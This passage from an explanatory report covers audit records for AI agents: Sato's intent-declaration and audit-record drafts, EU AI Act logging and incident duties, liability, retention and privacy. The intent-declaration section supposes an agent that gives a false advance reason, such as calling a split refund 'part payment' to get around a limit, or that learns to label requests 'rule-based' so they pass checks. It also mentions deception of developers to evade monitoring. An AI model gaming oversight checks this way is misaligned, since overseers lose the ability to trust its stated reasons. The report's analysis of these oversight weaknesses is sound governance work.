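*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a format for an agent to state its reasons before each action, when the outcome is still unknown. It is a companion to Sato's proposal for session audit records, and both are individual Internet-Drafts. Version 02 is dated 23 May 2026 and was set to expire on 23 November.

Before every action, the agent submits a short declaration to the software that enforces the rules. The declaration contains the requested action, the goal, the basis for the decision, the agent's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and its view of whether a person should decide. The software writes the declaration to the event log before it lets the action run. It records both the time given by the agent and the time it received the declaration. Afterwards, it compares the action with the declaration.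 If they don't match, it records a critical finding and alerts a person.

The draft has a separate category for retries. The agent must identify the earlier refusal, explain what has changed and state why the new attempt should succeed. The software counts earlier refusals of the same action from its own log and ignores any number the agent supplies. In the refund session, the declaration at 10:04 might have read, "The check refused $260. The customer accepts part payment, so I am requesting $130." An investigator could check the claim about part payment against the customer's message in minutes. The policy check could also send any second attempt to the manager.

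Sato writes that declaring the reasons first makes "ex-post fabrication of intent structurally impossible". If the log itself is protected, neither the agent nor the retailer can have invented the 10:04:48 declaration after the complaint. But an agent can just as easily give a false reason in advance. The software's comparison does not detect this, because it tests only whether the agent did what it declared. An agent that declares a $130 refund as "part payment" and then pays $130 passes, even if its aim was to get around the limit. The draft acknowledges a similar weakness in the confidence score, which the software does not verify.

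The declaration could even make false reasons more likely. Sato wants policy checks to consider the stated basis for an action, for example by treating an action that follows a fixed rule differently from one the agent inferred. If "rule-based" requests pass more easily, training or trial and error could teach an agent to label its requests that way. The retailer should therefore let a declaration make a check stricter but never more lenient.

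Sato also lets an operator hide declarations from ordinary auditors for confidentiality, as long as the session audit record documents the restriction. An investigator who finds a session without visible declarations should first check the record for a restriction, then ask the operator to show the declarations to an external auditor.

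## What records does the law require?

None of the main laws that apply to AI agents requires a session audit record by name. Some require companies to log what their software does, some require reports after an incident, and some let a court order a company to hand over its records. Whether most of these laws apply depends on how the software is used, so an agent that issues shop refunds may fall outside a law that covers a nearly identical agent in a benefits office.

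### Which AI systems are high-risk?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains the most detailed logging duties for AI. They apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are regulated products or safety components of such products, and Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III.

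INNOQ's *Annex III*, an unofficial abridgement, includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections. The annex covers only specific uses within each area. Under essential services, for example, the European Commission's *Essential Services* describes systems that evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits.

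Suppose the provider of the refund agent sells a second version to a city, which uses it to decide who receives emergency housing payments. Both versions use the same model and harness, check requests against rules, and pay out money. The refund agent is not on the list of high-risk uses, but the housing agent is high-risk because a wrong refusal could leave a family without a home.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems with an Annex III use, including those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A version that only sorted housing applications by date might qualify. The provider must document its reasons before it sells such a system, and national authorities can ask to see them. The Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications in May 2026, and Latvia's central bank still lists them as a draft.

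The Act has no separate class for agents. A 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes showing which technologies each outside assessor is qualified to examine. The mention doesn't make any agent high-risk or add to what its log must contain.

### What must the logs make possible?

The first paragraph of *Article 12*, the EU AI Act's provision on record-keeping, says that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The provider must therefore design the system so that it can keep a log. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover how long companies must keep the logs.

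The second paragraph requires the system to be able to record events relevant to three purposes. The right-hand column below lists suggested entries that would serve each purpose for the housing agent. The Act does not list these entries.

| Purpose in Article 12(2) | Useful entries for the housing agent |
|---|---|
| Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification | Refusals that staff later overturned; changes to the model, standing instructions or tools |
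| Helping the provider to monitor the system after sale | Decisions, errors and the version that produced them |
| Helping the deployer to monitor the system in use | Cases sent to a person, actions that the policy check refused, and sessions that ended early |

A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Replacing the model behind the housing agent could be one, so the log should record when that happens.

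The third paragraph is the only one with a list of minimum contents:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database against which the system checked its input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

This list applies only to systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, which covers remote biometric identification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. An example is a police system that compares faces in camera footage with a database. Article 12(3) therefore requires the police system to log when each search started and ended, but not why it ended. Article 12(3) does not require the housing agent to log when its sessions start or end.

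Article 12 specifies no fields for tool calls, delegation or closure reasons. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise find no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6). They suggest that companies may want to log more than the law requires, for their own protection.

A provider would be taking a risk if it left these facts out. Suppose the housing agent asks a second agent to check each applicant's income, and the second agent misreads a disability payment as a salary. If the log omits the handover, the provider can see the wrongful refusal but can't trace its cause. The provider would then struggle to argue that the log helps to identify risks. Omitting a closure reason could likewise keep the city from noticing a software fault.

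*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a research paper, argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is an academic interpretation, and Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which leaves room for a narrower reading, especially for simple systems.

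### Monitoring after sale

The second purpose in Article 12(2) refers to the European Commission's *Article 72*, which requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale. A provider must actively collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether the system still complies with the Act. Deployers hold much of this data. For example, the housing agent's provider may see the software's errors, but only the city knows which refusals its staff overturned. Their contract should therefore state which records the city will share.

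Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This is the closest these provisions come to addressing delegation between agents. A provider could hardly do that analysis for the housing agent without some record of its requests to the income-checking agent, but the Act does not specify the record's format.

The Act originally called for a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so providers will have more freedom to design their own plans.

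### Reporting serious incidents

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they occurred. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
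- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. This falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

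A good log helps a provider meet these limits. If the housing agent's misreading of disability payments led to unlawful discrimination, the provider would have at most 15 days to report it. Staff could find the affected decisions in an afternoon if each delegation had been recorded, but otherwise they might spend most of the 15 days asking two companies for data.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before starting any investigation that involves altering the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, it would have to tell them before changing the live agent's standing instructions to see whether the errors stopped. Rerunning old sessions on a separate copy should be acceptable, since it leaves the original system unchanged.

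Some reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Since July 2026 it has also supervised many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model. It can order the companies it supervises to keep any data and documents it needs to check their compliance, and can fine them if they do not. If the housing agent's provider had also made the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the provider, but a national authority would still supervise the city.

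Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class of models, to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Pustozerova and colleagues consider a section of the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models its most detailed guidance on incident reporting. Neither Article 55 nor the code requires model providers to keep records of customers' ordinary sessions.

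### Where the Governance Audit Record draft misreads Article 12

Sato includes a table that maps parts of Article 12 to mechanisms in the Governance Audit Record draft. The draft calls this mapping normative and invites companies to cite it in their compliance documents. Much of the table does not match the official text.

| Provision, according to the draft | What Article 12 contains | Does it match? |
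|---|---|---|
| 12(1): automatic logging | A system must technically allow automatic logging | Yes; the draft's ban on suppressing entries goes further |
| 12(2): a logging period suited to the system's purpose | Three purposes that the logged events must serve, and no period | No |
| 12(3): traceability of the system's operation | Traceability is in 12(2); 12(3) lists minimum contents for remote biometric identification | Wrong paragraph |
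| 12(3): a record of human oversight | The identity of people who verify a biometric result | Only for those biometric systems |
| 12(3): a record of the policy applied | Nothing about policy | No |

The second row may come from confusing Article 12 with Article 19, which does cover retention periods. The draft's error about Article 12(3) is more serious, because it presents a rule for one type of biometric system as a general rule for AI systems. A company that relied on the table for its face-search system could also fail to log two required items, the reference database and the input that led to a match.

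The table also leaves out the three purposes in Article 12(2), the test most high-risk systems will have to meet. Sato's closing record has no field for the model, so a company that followed the schema alone might not record a model change that amounted to a substantial modification.

The log entries that Sato's draft requires are still useful. They link each human decision to the event that prompted it, identify the person who decided and give the reasons. They would help the housing agent's provider meet Article 12(2), so correcting the table would not require redesigning the log. The draft calls its mapping normative, but that binds only people who choose to follow the draft and gives a company no legal protection. The draft also expires in February 2027, months before Article 12 applies to anyone.

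### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 12 would have begun to apply to systems with Annex III uses.

| Duty | Applies from |
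|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI; measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, with two further bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including incident reports under Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people when they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Article 12 for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
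| Article 12 for regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the same two dates for the logging duty. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, warns that it is misleading to say simply that the Act was delayed, since nothing already in force was rolled back.

The start date for incident reporting is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and Pustozerova and colleagues both give 2 August 2026. But Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules in Article 6 that determine which systems are high-risk. A provider could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027. The Omnibus does not resolve this, so a cautious provider would prepare now to report incidents.

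Official guidance on these reports is also late. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka's account of the rules after the Omnibus still describes the guidance as a draft.

If a provider sells the first copy of a high-risk agent before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply to that copy and later ones only after a significant change to the agent's design. Agents change often, and providers and regulators may disagree about whether a new model or tool counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the housing agent, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

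### The logging standard

Technical standards could settle some questions that Article 12 leaves open. The main international one is ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes it as providing common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. The standard is meant to be used with a risk management system, so a company would first identify what could go wrong and then decide which events to log.

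The standard reached final draft in spring 2026 but was not yet final in June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists the European version as unpublished, with publication planned for June 2027. A companion European standard for the same article is at an earlier stage. It went out for comment in May 2026 and is due in May 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*).

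If both logging standards arrive on time, providers will have about six months to apply them before December 2027. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU lists a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system which follows it meets the matching requirements of the Act. Neither logging standard offers that presumption yet, so a company that claims today to be "certified for Article 12" can't mean that authorities will presume its system complies.

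### What if a court asks for the record?

The AI Act leaves compensation for injured people mostly to other laws, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It applies to companies through national laws, which member states must have in place by the same date.

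Suppose a family buys an agent that controls the heating in its home. On a freezing night the agent turns the heating off, a pipe bursts and the water ruins the furniture. The family sues the agent's provider. Normally the family would have to prove that the agent was defective, that the family suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but the provider holds the evidence about the agent.

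Article 9 of the directive deals with this imbalance. If the family presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the provider to present the evidence in an easily understood form. A session audit record would be easier to understand than thousands of raw log entries.

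Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the provider fails to disclose the relevant evidence. The provider may try to rebut this presumption. The family must still show that the defect caused the damage, although the court can presume this too if the damage is typical of such a defect.

A provider that never kept a session record is in a less certain position. Article 9 covers evidence "at its disposal", so the provider could argue that it has not failed to disclose anything. That argument may defeat one presumption, but it leaves the provider exposed in other ways:

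- **An obvious malfunction.** The court must presume a defect if the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction during normal use. Turning off the heating on a freezing night, with nobody having asked for it, could qualify.
- **Excessive difficulty.** The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that they are likely. A missing record may make that difficulty easier to demonstrate.
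- **A broken safety rule.** The court must presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once Article 12 applies, a family might argue that a high-risk system without proper logs meets this condition. Courts would have to decide whether a logging duty is that kind of requirement.
- **No rebuttal.** If the log showed that a resident had told the agent to turn the heating off, the provider could use it to defend itself. Without a log, it has little to offer.

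Deleting a record after a claim arrives would be harder to excuse than never having had one, because the provider once had the evidence at its disposal. No court has yet applied the new rules, so we can only predict how they will affect cases where logs are missing. Still, a provider that expects its agent to be near people or property has good reason to keep a record.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss.

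### Binding rules in the United States

US record-keeping rules mostly depend on the industry, and many predate AI agents. They apply because of what the business does, whether a person or an AI agent does the work.

Securities brokers have the most specific duties. Rule 17a-3 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a broker to record each customer order, including orders it did not carry out. The entry must include the order's terms, the account, the time the broker received the order and any execution price. If an agent placed share orders for customers, the broker would have to record even those that never went through. The rule is more exact here than the AI Act, which never mentions refused actions.

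Under Rule 17a-4, a broker can store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a complete audit trail with the time of every change and deletion. The trail must allow someone to recreate the original record and, where applicable, must identify the individual who changed it. A hash chain could help a broker meet this rule, but the rule does not require one. Neither rule requires the broker to record an agent's mandate or the reason its session closed.

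The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, is broader. It applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and contractors that handle patient data for them. They must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic patient information, and must regularly review records such as audit logs. If a hospital's agent reads patient files, the hospital must be able to examine what the agent did. The rule doesn't list the fields to record, so the hospital must decide whether to log each file, each tool call or each session.

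State laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, apply to the companies that develop them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

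In California, one type of critical safety incident that developers must report is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. A developer would need reliable session records to tell whether this had happened, but the law does not specify which logs to keep for that purpose. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

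New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027. It too is aimed at large developers of frontier models, so a shop or hospital that only uses such a model has no duty to report under either state's law.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has addressed agents more directly in its non-binding *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The framework is separate from the Singapore Consensus, which concerns research priorities.

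The framework recommends that companies assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. This includes restricting the agent's tools and data, giving it a traceable identity, requiring human approval at important points, and monitoring the agent after release.

These recommendations closely match the mandate, the approvals and the event log in a session record. A company can ignore them without breaking the law, though a customer could make them binding by contract. The framework is more useful for designing an agent's controls than for choosing a file format, since it does not prescribe one.

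### Which rules apply to the refund agent?

If the retailer sells to customers in the EU, the United States and Singapore, few of these rules require it to keep a record of the refund session.

| Rule | Status | Does it apply to the refund agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 72 and 73 | Binding, with Article 12 from December 2027 at the earliest | No, because shop refunds are not a high-risk use |
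| AI Act, Article 50 | Binding | Yes, if the agent talks to customers in the EU; it requires disclosure that they are dealing with AI, not a session log |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Only to the provider of the underlying model, if the model has systemic risk |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Voluntary standard, in draft | The retailer may choose to follow it |
| Product Liability Directive | Binding through national law | Not to a missing or wrong refund, which is a purely financial loss |
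| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Binding | No, because the retailer is not a securities broker |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding | No, unless the retailer is covered, for example through a pharmacy, and the agent uses patient data |
| California and New York laws on frontier models | Binding; New York's from January 2027 | No, because they apply to the model's developer |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Guidance | The retailer may choose to follow it |

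A small change in use could make the agent high-risk, for example if it also judged whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The session records show how many seconds the shift manager took to approve each refund. If the retailer fed those times into an AI system that rated its managers, that system could also be high-risk under the Act's rules on employment.

The retailer also has duties unrelated to AI. Data protection law governs the customers' details in the log, and accounting and tax rules require the retailer to account for the $2,740 it refunded. Those accounts would not normally include the 2 refusals, the 7 untouched orders or the reason the session closed, so recording them is up to the retailer.

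## How long should records be kept, and who may read them?

At some point the retailer has to delete the records of its 3 December session. If it deletes them in January, nobody can answer a customer who complains in spring. If it never deletes them, customers' messages and employees' decisions stay in a database that someone could steal, misuse or demand in court.

### Retention periods compared

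The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, covers providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers.

The company that runs the model may also keep a copy of what the agent sent and received. OpenAI publishes its retention periods in a developer guide, and Anthropic publishes those for Claude models in *API and data retention* and *Covered Models*. The table shows both companies' terms as of autumn 2026.

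| Rule or service | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Logs of a high-risk system that the provider controls | At least 6 months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Logs of a high-risk system that the deployer controls | At least 6 months |
| Sato's draft | Session audit records | At least 12 months (recommended) |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | A US broker's records of customer orders | At least 3 years |
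| HIPAA Security Rule | Written policies and required documentation | 6 years |
| OpenAI, ordinary requests | Logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, agents service | The agent's stored data | Until the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic, most models | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days, then automatic deletion |
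| Anthropic, hosted agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic, agents on employees' computers | Session transcripts | 6 years, unless the employer sets another period |
| Zero-retention contracts | Prompts and outputs of eligible services | None after the reply, with exceptions |

A retention period of "until the customer deletes it" sets no minimum or maximum. An employee could delete a hosted session tomorrow, or the transcript could remain for ten years because no one remembered to delete it. HIPAA's six-year retention provision covers documentation but does not name audit logs, so a hospital has to decide how long to keep those logs.

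The AI Act's six-month requirement also applies only to logs under a company's control. Suppose the harness of the city's housing agent saves no prompts, and the model's developer deletes its copy after 30 days. The city might comply with the Act and still have no prompts to read in the second month. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a technical blog post, therefore advises companies to save the model's full input themselves. The harness should save it just before each call, the only moment when the whole input exists in one place.

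That copy matters even more under a zero-retention contract, which prevents the model's developer from storing prompts and outputs after the model replies. These contracts don't cover OpenAI's agents service or Anthropic's hosted agents. Even under such a contract, Anthropic may keep sessions for up to two years if its safety systems flag them, and OpenAI can exclude a model from a particular customer's zero-retention terms if it needs to investigate a severe risk.

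Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its most capable models because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the company spoke with more than 100 business customers, and many in regulated industries found the requirement hard to accept. The article's title overstates the change, since 30 days remains the default. For a limited time, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models. It is also introducing an option for customers to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

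### Harm that appears after the records have gone

Some harm takes longer than 30 days to appear. In the memory attack described earlier, the agent saved a harmful note on 20 November and used it on 3 December. If the agent had first used the note in February, a copy of the November session kept for 30 days would have expired. A claim over the home heating agent could come much later, because the Product Liability Directive generally allows claims until ten years after a product goes on sale.

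Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They also propose setting longer periods in advance for riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or buying things through a user's account. They accept that zero-retention contracts may rule out a thorough investigation, and suggest that strict limits on who can get these contracts might reduce misuse.

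An extension can save only records that still exist, so the default period has to be longer than the usual delay before someone notices a problem. The retailer can measure that delay from past complaints. If 95 of its last 100 refund complaints arrived within 140 days of the refund, a 30-day period would be far too short and six months would be reasonable.

When a complaint arrives, the retailer should place a hold on the session, which stops automatic deletion. The hold should also cover any parent and child sessions, and earlier sessions that produced notes the agent used. Each hold needs an owner, a reason and a review date, or the records may stay on hold indefinitely. Sato's draft recommends that the software warn auditors when a session audit record is about to expire, so they have a last chance to request a hold.

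Sato recommends keeping the session audit record for 12 months, but the record has no field for refund amounts. The retailer therefore needs to keep the log entries that contain those amounts for 12 months too.

### The case against keeping everything

A customer who asks for a refund may explain that a relative has died or that a medical device didn't work. Some customers paste passwords or card numbers into the chat. A busy agent's log collects thousands of these messages, most of which nobody will ever need.

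Logs also show how employees work. Coder's gateway lists the person who started each session and the last prompt, and is partly meant to detect policy violations. But Coder warns that the gateway cannot be used to determine for certain whether a request came from a person or an agent, because some coding tools insert their own instructions where the user's words should be. An employer could therefore question an employee about a prompt that software wrote. Under Anthropic's default retention period for agents on employees' computers, the employer could do so almost six years later.

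A large collection of logs is also worth stealing. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. If DeepSeek had already deleted the old chats, the database would not have exposed them.

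### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. An order number counts if the retailer can use it to look up the customer. Four of the law's requirements matter most for session records.

The retailer must first have a specific purpose for keeping the data, such as resolving disputes. It may not later use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose, so it could not simply reuse the refund log to rank its shift managers. It must also collect no more than the purpose requires. It could easily justify recording the amount and date of a refund, but not the customer's whole order history.

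The third requirement is a limit on storage. The retailer may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, but the GDPR doesn't specify a number of days. The retailer has to choose a period and be able to defend it. The complaint figures above would help with this.

People can ask a company to erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it. The company can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or it needs the data for a legal claim. Suppose the customer with order 1004 asks the retailer to erase everything in June. The retailer can keep its record of the $80 payment for tax purposes. But it would struggle to justify keeping a message about the customer's illness if the dispute ended in January.

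The AI Act does not override these rules. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, "in particular" EU data protection law, provides otherwise. A city could not keep every message sent to its housing agent for six months merely because the Act requires logs.

Erasure conflicts with the protections against tampering. If the retailer deletes one entry from a hash chain, the rest no longer passes the check, and the deletion looks the same as an attempt to hide something. Sato's draft forbids any agent, application or person to change or delete audit records. It recommends a minimum retention period but sets no maximum.

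Transparency logs make the conflict worse because nobody can edit or remove their entries. Sato's software submits the entire session audit record to such a log, including a readable summary of each goal the agent declared. If the agent writes "refund Ana Ruiz for her wheelchair" as a goal, the log permanently holds a customer's name and a hint about her health. The draft also lets outside auditors register a package of records in the log, including every event log entry in scope. The retailer would do better to submit only a hash of each record, although this departs from the draft's format.

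### Erasing data without breaking the log

The simplest method is redaction at capture, in which the software removes sensitive text before it writes the entry. It works well for secrets with a recognisable form. When a user of Anthropic's coding agent agrees to share a transcript as feedback, Anthropic removes text that matches known patterns for keys and access tokens. It uploads the rest unchanged, including source code, and keeps it for up to six months. Pattern matching would miss a sentence such as "my password is my dog's name, Biscuit".

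Redaction can also remove too much. If the software had deleted a customer's message suggesting two smaller payments, an investigator could not have explained why the agent retried order 1017. Ezell and colleagues would redact only the copy that goes into an incident report.

A second method is to store the content separately from its hash. Darinor recommends keeping the hash in the log entry and the full text in other storage that the company controls. The retailer can then delete a customer's message, and the hash chain still passes its check because it never contained the message.

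However, anyone can test guesses against a hash, and some content is easy to guess. A typical card number has 16 digits. If an attacker knows the first six, which identify the bank, and the log shows the last four, only a million combinations are left. The last digit is a check on the others, which rules out all but 100,000 of them. A laptop can hash them all in less than a second and find the match.

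A salt prevents this. It is a long random value that the software adds to the content before hashing:

stored hash = SHA-256(salt | content)

The software keeps the salt with the content, and the retailer deletes both together. An attacker would then have to guess the salt as well as the content, and a 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Each entry needs its own salt because deleting a shared one would affect every other entry.

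Salts make it harder to match records between companies. The retailer and the payment company can compare hashes of a request only if both used the same salt. The retailer would have to share the salt with the payment company, and the hash would be safe from guessing only after both had deleted the salt.

The last method is to encrypt each customer's content with a separate key and destroy the key when the content is due for deletion. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including copies in old backups that would be slow to edit. It fails if anyone kept the key or already exported the readable text, for example in a package for an auditor. No one can prove that they kept no copy of a key. Order numbers and times outside the encrypted part also remain and may still identify the customer.

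Whichever method the retailer chooses, it should add an entry for each erasure that gives the date, the reason and the person responsible. A reader who finds a hash without content can then tell a lawful erasure from a suspicious gap.

### When a court overrides deletion

A court order can also override a retention policy. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and argued that chats deleted by users might contain evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to most ChatGPT users and to ordinary business customers who used the models through OpenAI's API. OpenAI therefore kept chats that users had deleted, which it would normally have erased within 30 days.

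OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld it in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved. In November, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats, written by people who were not parties to the case, with identifying details removed. The district judge upheld this order in January 2026.

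The preservation order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had none of their chats to preserve. This is the strongest practical argument for collecting less. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's current terms allow longer retention when the law requires it, so 30 days is the normal period but not a guarantee.

The retailer should word its own privacy notice in the same way. It should also be able to place a hold on a few sessions while deletion continues for the rest. If a court asks for evidence about order 1017, a retailer that can quickly find the relevant sessions has a better argument against having to preserve everything.

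### Who should read what

One version of the record cannot suit every reader. A full log exposes customers' data to developers who don't need it, and a short summary may leave out what an auditor has to check. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend a separate view for each role, with the same action identifier in every view so that readers can tell they are discussing the same event. For the refund agent, the views might look like this:

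| Reader | What they need | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Steps, errors and tool responses | No customer names or messages unless a fault depends on them |
| Shift manager | The refund awaiting approval and the facts behind it | No access to the rest of the log |
| Internal auditor | The log, the rules, the approvals and their reasons | Can read but not change; may not approve refunds |
| Outside auditor or regulator | Records of the sessions under review | Access ends on a fixed date |
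| Customer | What the agent did with their order, and how to object | Nothing about other customers |

The limits on the shift manager and the auditors follow Sato's draft, which separates the people who approve actions from those who audit them. An auditor may not be in the chain of people who decide on an agent's requests, and the software must reject any configuration that puts one there. Otherwise, a shift manager who had approved 12 refunds without reading them could also certify that the approvals were sound. A shop with only one manager would have to bring in an outside auditor.

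Outside auditors receive a signed package of records instead of direct access to the data, and the software logs when their access begins and ends. The company under audit chooses which sessions the package covers, so it could leave out an embarrassing one. Readers of the auditor's conclusions should first check the scope. The scope can also be too wide, because the draft defines it by session, type of object and time, with no filter for a single customer. An auditor investigating a complaint about one refund would receive the entries for all 40 orders.

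Darinor recommends letting the agent's software add entries but not read, change or delete them, and giving reviewers separate credentials. Without read access, the agent cannot leak the messages in its old logs.

The retailer should also log who reads the records and why. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that customers have a right to know when and why staff consulted their data, but not normally the employees' names. Anthropic offers eligible customers logs of access to the data it retains.

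### What affected people can see

Sato's draft gives audit roles to people who decide on requests, internal auditors, outside auditors and the software's own checks, but not to the customer. Shi and DiFranzo found the same omission in a wider range of sources. They examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers and 17 others that were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One person judged whether each document clearly described certain functions.

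Of the 63 documents, 40 clearly described the agent's tools and 37 clearly described logs or other traces of its actions. Only 6 made clear when someone could stop an action before it took effect, and 2 explained how to repair the damage afterwards. Only 1 described how a person could challenge an action, and it discussed contestable AI in general rather than a working agent. Thirty documents clearly acknowledged effects on people other than the user, but they rarely explained how those people would find out. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that traces mainly serve developers looking for faults.

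This is moderate evidence. The researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and no second person checked the judgements. There is also little reason to describe a complaints procedure in a research paper about a coding agent. The 17 other documents show a similar pattern, though. Nine clearly described traces, and one described a way to challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo did not study any deployed systems or speak to affected people, so a company may have good procedures that its public documents leave out.

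Article 26(11) of the AI Act would require the city to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide their cases, but would not entitle them to see the log. The GDPR lets people request a copy of their personal data, which can include log entries. But a person has to know that an agent acted and which company is responsible to make a useful request.

The retailer can solve this by sending each customer a short notice with an identifier. For order 1017, it might read: "On 3 December our automated agent did not pay your $260 refund, because it may pay at most $200. Our customer service team will decide by 10 December. To object or ask for the full entry, quote R-1203-1017." The retailer should keep the entry at least until the customer has had a fair chance to reply.
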